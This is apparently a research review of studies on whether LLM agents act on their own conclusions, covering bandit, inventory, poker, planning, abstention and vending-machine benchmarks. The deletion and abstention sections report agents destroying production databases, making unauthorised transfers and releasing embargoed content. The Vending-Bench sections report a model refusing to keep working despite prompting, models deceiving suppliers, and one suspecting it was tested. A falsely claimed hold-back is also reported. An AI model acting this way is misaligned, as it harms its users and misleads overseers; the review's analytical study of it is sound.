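*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic gambling problem called the multi-armed bandit. A player has several coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The player has 50 presses to get the highest total reward, so it has to choose between the button that has given the best rewards so far and others that might be better.

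A standard algorithm for this, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score. A common version is

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After 20 presses, a button that averaged 0.5 over ten presses scores about 1.27, and one that averaged 0.2 over two presses scores about 1.93. The algorithm presses the less familiar button, because its true average could still be high. A button that the player has never pressed always comes top.

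The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations gave the right button the highest score 87% of the time, but it pressed that button much less often. The breakdown in the conference version, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), implies that after a correct calculation the model pressed the top-scoring button about 24% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried about 64% of the time.

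Those two choices can differ only when the model has never pressed the top-scoring button. So in most of these failures, an untried button had the highest calculated score, but the model pressed one it had already tried. When Schmied and colleagues had the model try every button at the start, it almost matched UCB.

The model clearly failed to follow a correct calculation, but it may still have acted on its conclusion. The researchers graded the calculation and the press, but not any decision the model made in between. It may have calculated that blue scored highest, decided that green was safer, and pressed green as it intended.

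The models were also small, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest copied the button that appeared most often in its context, regardless of its reward, in 96% of cases. The largest did so in 14%, which fits Gumaan's finding that the tendency to copy a failed call weakens as models grow.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. Both earned more, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for each untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the other two. Their main results show that the trained models played better, but don't include a new measurement of the gap.

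### Diagnosing the problem and running out of stock

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on a longer task. An agent runs the ordering desk of an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep total costs down. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, but the agent can fly in at most 20 units a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

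These costs depend on six things the agent can't observe directly: demand, a supplier's health, the freight market, port congestion, batch quality, and whether the Suez Canal is open. The agent sees only symptoms, such as waiting times for a berth, and some are misleading. A false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. Every week the agent has to write a rationale for its order, and a separate language model records which of the six problems the agent named.

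A high bill alone wouldn't show whether an agent had misread the symptoms or responded to them badly. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference policy that sees the same weekly reports as the agent. It updates its probabilities for each hidden factor by Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes whichever action on a short menu is cheapest on average. They also calculated the cost of a simple rule that ignores all the symptoms and orders up to a fixed stock level every week. An agent's skill score is

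skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and 1 means it matched the reference policy. In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and the agent $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the agent saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so the agent scored 562/2,169, or 0.26.

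Hidden events follow a script that the agent's actions can't change, so every policy faces the same shocks. Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 such scripts. In the 15 scripts they call persistent, several weeks of port congestion overlap with a rise in demand.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill | Stockouts in diagnosed weeks, persistent scripts | Stockouts in diagnosed weeks, all scripts | Stockouts in undiagnosed weeks, all scripts |
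|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 43% | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 37% | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 40% | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 34% | 24% | 12% |

All four models detected most of the problems, usually in the week they began. But two of them spent more on average than a rule that ignores every symptom, and those two were slightly faster to name the problems they found. (Detection carries no penalty for false alarms, so a model that complains about everything would score well on it.)

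Deb and Krishnan warn against reading the stockout columns as direct evidence of a knowing-doing gap. Every model ran out of stock more often in "diagnosed" weeks, when it correctly named a current problem, than in weeks when it missed one, probably because a problem bad enough to notice is also bad enough to empty the shelves. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. Sea freight takes three weeks, so an agent that spots a problem at once may already be too late to avoid some shortage.

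An agent can also avoid stockouts by spending too much. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more when 117 were already on their way and demand was about 20 a week. It scored −1.45. Deb and Krishnan suspect that this kind of overreaction explains why the two weakest models had low stockout rates and high costs, though they base this on reading individual runs. They have measurements for Claude Sonnet 5. On each of the nine scripts where it did worse than the simple rule, its spending on air freight exceeded the whole difference. GPT-5.4 underreacted instead. It never locked in freight rates on 87% of the scripts where those rates spiked, though it named the spikes in its rationales.

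Claude Sonnet 5 also diagnosed a problem correctly but persisted with a bad response. In week 16 it noticed congestion building at the port and skipped its sea order, planning to reassess once conditions eased. By week 22 it had no stock but still ordered nothing, reasoning that the 104 units in transit would cover several weeks. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

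Here the agent did what it had decided to do. Its mistake was treating trapped stock as available when it went from the diagnosis to the decision.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know. This probably explains the large differences between the four models, which all had the same information. It is less certain to explain the whole shortfall, because the reference policy uses the true probabilities that govern the hidden factors, such as the 0.85 chance that a congested port stays congested for another week. The models are given only a description in words. An agent that names the congestion but expects it to clear next week has an incomplete diagnosis, and waiting may be sensible given that expectation.

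### Where the reasoning goes wrong in poker

To find out whether agents carry out their decisions, researchers have to record each decision separately from the action. Wang (2026) did this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* with language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. The models wrote their reasoning, then a line stating their decision ("fold", "check", "call" or "raise"), then the move itself in a format the software could execute.

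The decision and the move disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also tried to identify the decision by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", which gave disagreement rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of this apparent gap came from the search method, which often picked the wrong move when the reasoning mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

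These models almost always did what they had just said they would do. But the decision and the move were a few words apart in the same response, with no new observation between them. This test can't detect failures over longer gaps, such as when an agent writes at hour six that it will switch to approach B and then spends hour seven on A. That agent has had much more opportunity to lose track of its decision.

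Wang found more trouble in the step from reasoning to decision. In a separate experiment, Haiku had to write out its chance of winning the hand, the pot odds (the share of the final pot it would have to pay to call), a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so it should have raised. It restated the rule correctly but decided to call because its hand was of "marginal strength".

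In 62% of its decisions, Haiku chose the move that a simulation and the rule recommended. Of the errors that Wang could classify, 37.8% began with a poor estimate of the chance of winning, 33.4% misapplied the rule to reasonable estimates, and 28.8% were borderline. Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of the misapplications, whereas poor arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions.

Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without reconsidering the quality of its hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so Haiku could have followed the rule in many of the cases where it didn't. The problem also varies between models. Misapplied rules accounted for only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

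This resembles weakness of will as Davidson described it. But the rule Haiku wrote down came from the prompt, and Wang describes it as a simplified heuristic. Haiku may have acted on its own judgement that a player shouldn't raise with a middling hand against several opponents. Its decision contradicted the written rule, which is weaker evidence of irrationality than contradicting its own judgement of what was best.

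Wang's result also suggests another reading of the bandit study. Like Haiku, Gemma2 may have written correct numbers but drawn an overcautious decision from them. If so, a developer trying to fix this should work on how the model gets from numbers to decisions, because it may already carry out its decisions reliably.

### Answering a question that has no answer

The agent has to act in both the warehouse and the poker game, but Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, studied whether models act when they have good reason not to. The models played an analyst whose client asks about something almost as unpredictable as a coin flip, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. They could answer with a probability, search the web (which could not reveal the outcome), or tell the client that nobody can know.

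Across twelve models, the share of cases they chose to answer rose from 6.5% with the question alone to 54.0% when the prompt included a panel of technical market indicators, but their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related experiment, made-up indicators had nearly the same effect as real ones. Models answered 24.5% of the time without a panel, 37.6% with a real one and 36.8% with one that Aggarwal had made up.

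Aggarwal concludes that the panel changes the decision to act without changing the belief. That dissociation is real, but belief and act conflict less than the 48-point rise implies. The figure with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5% if only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count. Most of the models that answered were therefore giving the client close to even odds, which a model can do while still thinking the price is unpredictable. The rise is also an average across models that differed widely. Three accounted for most of the effect, two responded weakly, four never answered, and three answered regardless of what the panel contained.

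Asking for the judgement first made a large difference. When Aggarwal had the models classify the question before choosing what to do, they called it inherently unpredictable 90% of the time and then answered only 0.4% of those questions. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that after Qwen3-8B stated whether it needed a calculator, it rarely contradicted that judgement. In both cases, the judgement was in the context when the model acted.

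Another possible explanation for Aggarwal's result is that the question hinted at the right response. In pilot runs, an explicit "unknowable" option had the same effect. But a further experiment also suggests that models need room to write. Aggarwal trained a model with three billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions, using made-up cases about dice, coins and jars. The model learned to do this, even in areas the training hadn't covered, but only if the response format let it reason before choosing. In one training run that used a variant of the method, the model answered all 48 unanswerable questions when a rigid format kept it from reasoning first.

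### Plans declared and plans carried out

Agents often state a plan at the start of a task and carry it out over many steps. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on tasks from four benchmarks covering web browsing, software repair and simulated household chores. Each model wrote a plan, which the harness placed in its context while it worked one action at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step of the plan in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

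The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of the web benchmarks. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household chores, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

The checker agreed only modestly with two human judges (0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the judges agreed with each other about as modestly (0.35). Longer plans also have more steps to miss, so the share of runs that complete every step would fall with plan length even if agents were equally reliable at each step.

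An agent can have good reason to leave its plan. If it planned to fetch a mug from the cupboard but finds the mug on the table, it should skip the cupboard. Oota and colleagues also built software that forced each model to follow a particular kind of plan. This table gives the share of household chores completed.

| Model | Plan only in the context | Fixed plan, no revisions | One step at a time, with revisions | Subgoals given to separate workers |
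|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 56% | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15% | 52% | 55% | 60% |

Forcing the agent to follow a fixed plan helped Gemma greatly, DeepSeek a little and Qwen hardly at all. All three did better when they could revise the plan. The most successful method for DeepSeek, at 92%, carried out several candidate plans and chose the best result, but it also had a larger budget.

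These agents have the opposite problem to one that can't abandon a failed plan, but both behaviours show that a written plan has limited control over later steps. In poker, by contrast, moves matched decisions about 99% of the time, which suggests that a statement loses influence as the agent acts and reads new observations. The comparison is only suggestive, because a plan may be out of date by the agent's last step, while a poker decision has no time to become outdated.

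### Internal beliefs that change answers

One way to test whether a model's conclusions influence its behaviour is to change its internal representation of an answer and see whether what it says changes. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave the models questions with a false suggestion, such as that the French artist George Auriol worked in London. The model then had two candidate answers, Paris from its training and London from the prompt, and reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

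While a model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal activity into a separate run of the same model, at the place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If that run produced text about Paris, they counted Paris as present in the original activity. They repeated this across many layers and words to estimate which candidate answer dominated, and the dominant one tended to become the final answer. Attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia instead of an anonymous Reddit post made it more dominant.

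The researchers then strengthened the candidate that the model hadn't chosen, by adding activity that encoded it while the model was still reasoning. This made the strengthened candidate more probable relative to the other in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Random shifts would have done so half the time. This is the sort of causal test that Herrmann and Levinstein call for. The figures include any shift towards the strengthened candidate, so we can't tell from them how often the model's answer changed.

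"Belief" also has a loose meaning here. The method detects that a model's activity strongly represents London, which could happen because the model believes the claim or because it is preparing to repeat it. When the prompt says to treat the user's word as authoritative, a model could represent the claim as false and still be preparing to answer "London". The experiment shows that internal representations can drive what a model says, but not that an agent's belief that its approach has failed will drive what it does next.

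### Is the written conclusion the one in control?

Even when a model's statement and its act agree, the statement may not have caused the act. Something else in the network could produce both. The two could then disagree in a new situation where that cause affects only one of them.

In research on the faithfulness of written reasoning, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a misleading feature of a prompt could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in the model's explanation, as Wang recounts. An agent's own history could sway it in the same way. Six hours of text about approach A might make another hour on A more likely, through the copying that Gumaan measured, and the agent might then explain that A's latest results look promising. A developer who responded with better evidence about A would then be addressing the wrong cause.

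Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut a model's written reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone has reversed a key step, that step probably wasn't producing the answer. This seems more likely on easy questions, where *Reasoning Theater* found that a model's internal activity often reveals the answer early.

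In most of the experiments on agents, the researchers also required the agents to make the statement. Gemma2 had to write out an algorithm, Haiku had to restate a rule, and the warehouse agents couldn't place an order without a rationale. A model can produce text that a prompt requires without using it to choose an action. Haiku followed its rule more often when told to do so mechanically, which suggests that the influence of such text depends on the prompt's other instructions.

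Lanham's method would work on an agent that has judged its own approach. A researcher could let the agent write at hour six that approach A has failed, change the sentence to say that A is going well, and compare what the agent does at hour seven with each version. If it drops A only after the original sentence, the written conclusion has some effect on what it does. If it continues with A either way, something else determines its choice. The experiment would need a task in which agents admit that their own approach has failed, whereas the conclusions in the bandit, warehouse and poker studies were about buttons, ports and cards.

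## What do agents do after recognising failure in the middle of a task?

Coding agents sometimes write that something in their own work doesn't make sense, then carry on. This is closer to knowingly continuing a failed policy than the diagnoses in STOCKTAKE or the dead-end histories in the search experiment. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for such moments in records of coding agents' work.

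### Naming a problem and carrying on

Strained coherence, as they define it, has two parts:

- the agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict in its reasoning, such as a tool result that contradicts its plan;
- it then takes an action that doesn't resolve the conflict.

An agent can resolve a conflict by gathering information that would settle it, arguing for one side, revising its plan to fit both, or committing to an uncertain option because it is the best one available.

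In the paper's main example, an agent had to work out from data which variables influence which, and draw the answer as a diagram of arrows called a Bayesian network. The task specified that nothing influences the variable U, but a standard algorithm produced six arrows, two of them pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, then wrote code that simply reversed those two arrows, and the run failed.

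Pandya and colleagues object that the agent never investigated what had caused the contradiction, which could have been a hidden variable or too little data. But if Y and U really are linked and nothing influences U, the arrow must point from U to Y, so reversing it is a defensible repair. The agent may have failed because, in the same run, it also applied a tie-breaking rule to every remaining arrow, though the task reserved that rule for ambiguous ones.

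Another run is more like the agent that keeps working on approach A. The agent had to recover missing database records from a log file, and it wrote at steps 15, 25, 31 and 37 that the file was missing. At step 37 it added that it had searched thoroughly and had two options, one of which was to work with the five records it had. At step 38 it ran another integrity check on the same database. (The quotation in the paper stops before the other option, so the check may have been part of that.)

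Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 44 runs by an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It flagged 16 for strained coherence, and 15 of those failed, compared with 13 of the 28 it didn't flag. Three of the flagged runs had served as examples in the judge's instructions, but leaving them out barely changes the result.

The result was weaker for a second model, Gemma4-31B. Nine of its 12 flagged runs failed, compared with 17 of the 31 others. A gap at least that large, 20 percentage points, would arise by chance about three times in ten. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning, so the judge could not flag them.

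No human checked whether the flagged passages fit the definition. A program that counted words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" predicted failure in the Qwen runs about as well as the judge did. Of the 16 runs with the most such words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the judge's 16. The judge also read each run to its end, so signs that the work was going badly may have influenced what it flagged.

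Even if the flags are accurate, they don't show that carrying on caused the failures. A task that is too hard for an agent tends to produce both contradictions and failure, whatever the agent does about the contradictions. In the Qwen runs that were flagged and failed, the median first flag came 84% of the way through, with about nine steps left. By then some of these agents may have had no good options. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to step in when the agent names the conflict, make it resolve the conflict in some copies of the run, and compare the results with the copies they left alone.

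The study shows that agents sometimes acknowledge a problem and then act as if they had settled it. It doesn't count the conflicts that agents noticed and resolved, so it can't show how often agents carry on after noticing a problem.

### Tasks that can't be done

An agent may also continue with a hopeless task because it never realised it was hopeless. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 tasks to test whether agents stop when they should. They ran three strong models on tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human annotators checked 283 of the altered tasks and agreed that 94.7% were now impossible.

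The prompt told each model to assess whether it could do the task with the available tools and to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. It also forbade workarounds. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which a model didn't stop. This table gives that rate and average token use for four of the nine models.

| Model | False-continue rate | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued |
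|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

These include the best and worst rates. Across all nine models, continuing used on average between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The averages for continuing and stopping come from different tasks, though, so part of the difference may be that models fail to stop on tasks that take longer anyway.

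A model that wrongly continues instead of replying "STOP" may have overlooked the missing tool, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. The prompt gives it no way to report the problem and continue, and the researchers didn't sort the runs by what the models had written. They do describe models that recommended outside services the user could try, which suggests that those models had noticed. The prompt asks for the verdict before any work begins, so the test also provides little evidence about agents that discover a problem halfway through.

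Some false continues involved little or no further work. The researchers examined 100 cases that they describe as correct answers to impossible tasks, and in 91 the model had answered directly without calling the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. It is unclear how common such cases were, because the paper's count of correct answers equals the total number of false continues for every model on every benchmark. If that count were right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have solved 106 of 107 impossible customer-service tasks, although it solved only 17% of that benchmark's tasks when it had all the tools.

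The researchers also paired a model that plans with another that carries out the plan. The best pair had a false-continue rate of 2.6%, but the researchers tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a system that always replied "STOP" would get a perfect score.

### Tasks that shouldn't be done

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing every model on two versions of each task. The agent should act in the first version. The second differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a registry may list a different year from the document that the agent is supposed to summarise. Paired accuracy counts only the pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

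None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and abstained correctly on 59.1% of those where they should not. Only Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. Being able to do a task didn't help models recognise when they shouldn't do it. Models that passed the "act" version of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the "abstain" version.

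The tasks where the agent should abstain had four possible outcomes.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back but didn't say so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead but claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

In more than two-fifths of the failures, the agent didn't take the forbidden action but also didn't tell the user why. Those runs were unhelpful, but they aren't examples of an agent persisting with a failed policy.

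In 97 of the 263 pairs, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool result had already shown the agent the problem, so a lack of information can't explain those failures. But the agent may not have recognised what the information meant. For example, it could have read "2025" in the registry and never compared it with the "2024" in the document.

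The agent's own words are better evidence of recognition. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool they needed for verification was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500. Liu and colleagues describe the acknowledgement as coming before the transfers, although they list the transfers among cases where agents discover a problem only after acting.

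In a flight-booking task, seven models made the opposite mistake: they cancelled the flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They hadn't checked before acting, so they had no earlier conclusion to ignore. Liu and colleagues' benchmark can distinguish an agent that recognises a problem and continues from one that recognises it too late. But they found both patterns by reading individual runs and don't report how often each occurred, so we don't yet know which is more common.

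### Closing a business that hadn't failed

An agent that acts on its conclusions can do just as badly if those conclusions are wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine business with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order stock by email, fill the machine through a helper agent, and set prices. Each model ran the business five times.

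Many runs went wrong in the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. But the goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited and tried again.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took such an error as a sign that the business was collapsing. It also misremembered the condition for ending the simulation as ten days without sales, rather than ten days without paying the fee. It announced that the business had closed and, when the daily fee continued, reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness kept prompting it to continue its mission, but it kept refusing on the grounds that "the business is dead", though by its own accounting it still had $476.

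This agent acted closely in line with its conclusion for hundreds of messages. It could still have run the business in the simulation, so giving up was the mistake. Once it stopped trying to sell anything, it stopped getting the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. Its repeated refusals may have made recovery even harder, because it read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, and these would increasingly have consisted of those refusals.

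Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover in one run. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed and that it could not continue. Hundreds of messages later it started narrating its situation as a story, in which the agent listlessly checked its inbox. It then noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. This time it filled the machine and made some sales.

A full memory doesn't seem to explain these breakdowns. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, and across models the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.167). Sonnet was also capable of running the business. It had the highest average net worth of any model, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task.

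Later models have done much better on a harder version, which lasts a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 across five runs, with a reported spread of ±$1,074, according to *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, which made the benchmark. If one run had ended with only the original $500, the spread would have been at least three times as large, so none can have collapsed as Sonnet's did. Astra made only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

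A company's newest model can do worse than its predecessor. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. The main problem in those runs was dishonesty. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against them.

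*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a test in which AI models ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. It suspected all year that it was being tested. When a supplier went bankrupt, it thought this was a trap, and it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. It was right about being tested, but the simulation still rewarded larger orders.

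### A confession after the deletion

In a widely reported case from April 2026, an agent seemed at first to have knowingly broken its instructions. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single call to its cloud provider. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that the agent had ignored a rule against taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. The company had an outage of about 30 hours and recovered its data two days later.

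The agent also wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had violated. The founder, Jer Crane, said in a post quoted by Cape Argus (2026) that it did so "when asked to explain itself", after the data was deleted. By then its context would have included the deletion and the request for an explanation. A language model can infer from such a record that it broke a rule, even if it never considered the rule before acting.

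The confession may describe carelessness about the consequences rather than a knowing violation. The headline of Ticong (2026), *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, suggests that the agent hadn't checked what its command would do. That account may be inaccurate, since a model's explanation of why it acted can be as unreliable as its other explanations.

An earlier case followed the same order. Fortune reported in July 2025 that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes (Nolan, 2025). When questioned, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and said it had panicked. In both cases, only what the agent wrote before the deletion could show that it had recognised the problem in time to stop.

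## What makes an agent drop a failed policy?

Some remedies change a model or its instructions before it starts work, such as the further training on the bandit task or the instruction to apply the poker rule mechanically. When an agent gets stuck hours into a task, its weights are fixed and it has already read its instructions, but the harness can still change the history that the model reads, interrupt it with a reminder, or make it decide separately whether to continue.

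### Changing what the agent reads

Gumaan's small models became less likely to repeat a failed call when a short description of the failure replaced the call itself. This seems to be a reason to clean up an agent's history, although editing the history doesn't undo any changes the failed action may have made to a file or database.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with agents filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. They saved 319 moments when an agent had already entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. Every takeover began with the wrong value in the grid, and only the history differed. The table shows the share of the next few unfinished squares that ended up correct.

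| What the history showed | Squares right |
|---|---|
| The error, unedited | 50.1% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The error and a note identifying it and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| The agent entering the right value (false) | 43.7% |

The false history contained the right answer but still hurt performance, perhaps because a model is less likely to return to a square that the history marks as done. That can't be the whole explanation, because more of the loss came from other squares than from the falsified one.

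Most of the gain from the truthful note came from the square it named. In a follow-up, a note giving only the right value kept most of the benefit, while a note that pointed out the error without giving a replacement had no clear effect. The experiment therefore shows that agents use a correction when they get one, but it doesn't show that telling them they have failed is enough.

A second experiment varied the world as well as the history. After an agent had changed a database, the researchers made the history report either success or failure, and either kept the change or removed it. These are the shares of tasks that the next model completed:

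| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

A false report of failure can make an agent do its work twice. On tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. (The failure report also stated that no data had changed, so its wording may account for part of the effect.)

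Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote and annotated failed steps but didn't delete any. When Gumaan deleted them, the agent repeated itself far more. Together, the two studies suggest that a harness can safely remove the exact text of a failed call if it keeps a record of what went wrong and of any changes the call made. For example, if approach A has already moved half the records to a new database, an agent switching to approach B needs to know where they are.

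An agent's history can also be wrong without anyone editing it. In 393 of the 1,074 grid runs that an agent declared finished, the grid held a wrong value even though the agent's own history contained a confirmation that the value had been set.

### Reminding the agent at the right moment

In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) built ToolPulse, a monitor that interrupts a coding agent when it seems stuck. They tested it with three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks. Each model tried every task once without help and once with each of four kinds of message, for a total of 1,350 runs.

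The most common trigger was "strategic fixation". ToolPulse compares three consecutive stretches of the agent's recent steps and sends a message if all three are very similar. The simplest message says only that the agent's recent steps have been alike. Other versions add fixed advice, put the reminder and the tool's output in a structured format, or include suggestions from a second model.

An agent can respond to such a message by rewording its plan and carrying on as before. To separate this from a real change, a judge model read up to eight steps before each message and three after it. A change counted as substantive if the agent did at least one of these things:

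- revised its hypothesis or plan in light of what it had seen;
- changed its target, its source of evidence, or its method of diagnosis or repair;
- investigated why the earlier approach had stalled.

Paraphrasing the old reasoning didn't count as a change of policy, nor did making small changes to a search or using a different tool for the same purpose. An agent could keep using the same tool and still pass if it used the tool for a new purpose.

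The judge considered 1,134 of the 1,841 fixation messages justified, and the agent made a substantive change after 699 of those, or 62%. The simplest message was followed by a change 70% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for the other three. Warnings about identical calls were less effective. Agents stopped at once after 80 of 164 such warnings, or 49%, but in 60 of those 80 cases they started repeating themselves again later in the task.

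These figures don't show how much the messages helped, because the main experiment has no matching figure for agents that received no messages. A pilot study gives a rough comparison. After the detector found a loop, DeepSeek-V4-Pro looped again 89% of the time without messages and 75% with them. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 84% and 76%. Both comparisons rest on fewer than 40 loops per group.

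The messages also barely affected how many bugs the agents fixed. An agent can drop a bad approach without finding a good one. The agents fixed 101 of 270 bugs without help, and between 99 and 105 with each of the four kinds of message.

### Making the decision a separate step

An agent can ignore a reminder that arrives while it is working, but other systems stop the work and require a decision. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), agents divided 104 tasks on live websites into subgoals. After each attempt at a subgoal, a language model judged whether the agent had achieved it. If repeated attempts failed, the agent had to say whether its plan could be saved. It then either planned its next steps from where it was or started a new plan.

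Aghzal and colleagues report that one round of revising the plan substantially improved both subgoal completion and overall success. The revised plans matched human plans less closely, with exact matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% of steps for plans in ordinary language. This may not be a fault, because a person writing a plan in advance can't foresee every page. A more serious problem is that these agents failed mostly at carrying out steps, such as finding the right thing to click. A failed subgoal is therefore weak evidence against the plan, and an agent that discards the plan in response may be giving up a sound one.

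*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the decision to intervene outside the agent. A separate system checks the agent's last five steps for signs of failure, such as repetition or claims that the agent's observations don't support. When it finds one, it diagnoses the failure, looks up lessons from similar failures, and uses them to advise the agent. It then monitors the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered.

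They also ran much of the experiment that the strained-coherence study lacked. At 200 points where Sentry had intervened, they made two copies of the run, gave advice in one and left the other alone. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the advised copies and 33.5% of the others. The advised copy's final score was better in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and tied in 101. This is good evidence that intervening at such moments helps, at least for the 9-billion-parameter model used in most of their tests. But Sentry detected the failure, so the agent may not have recognised it.

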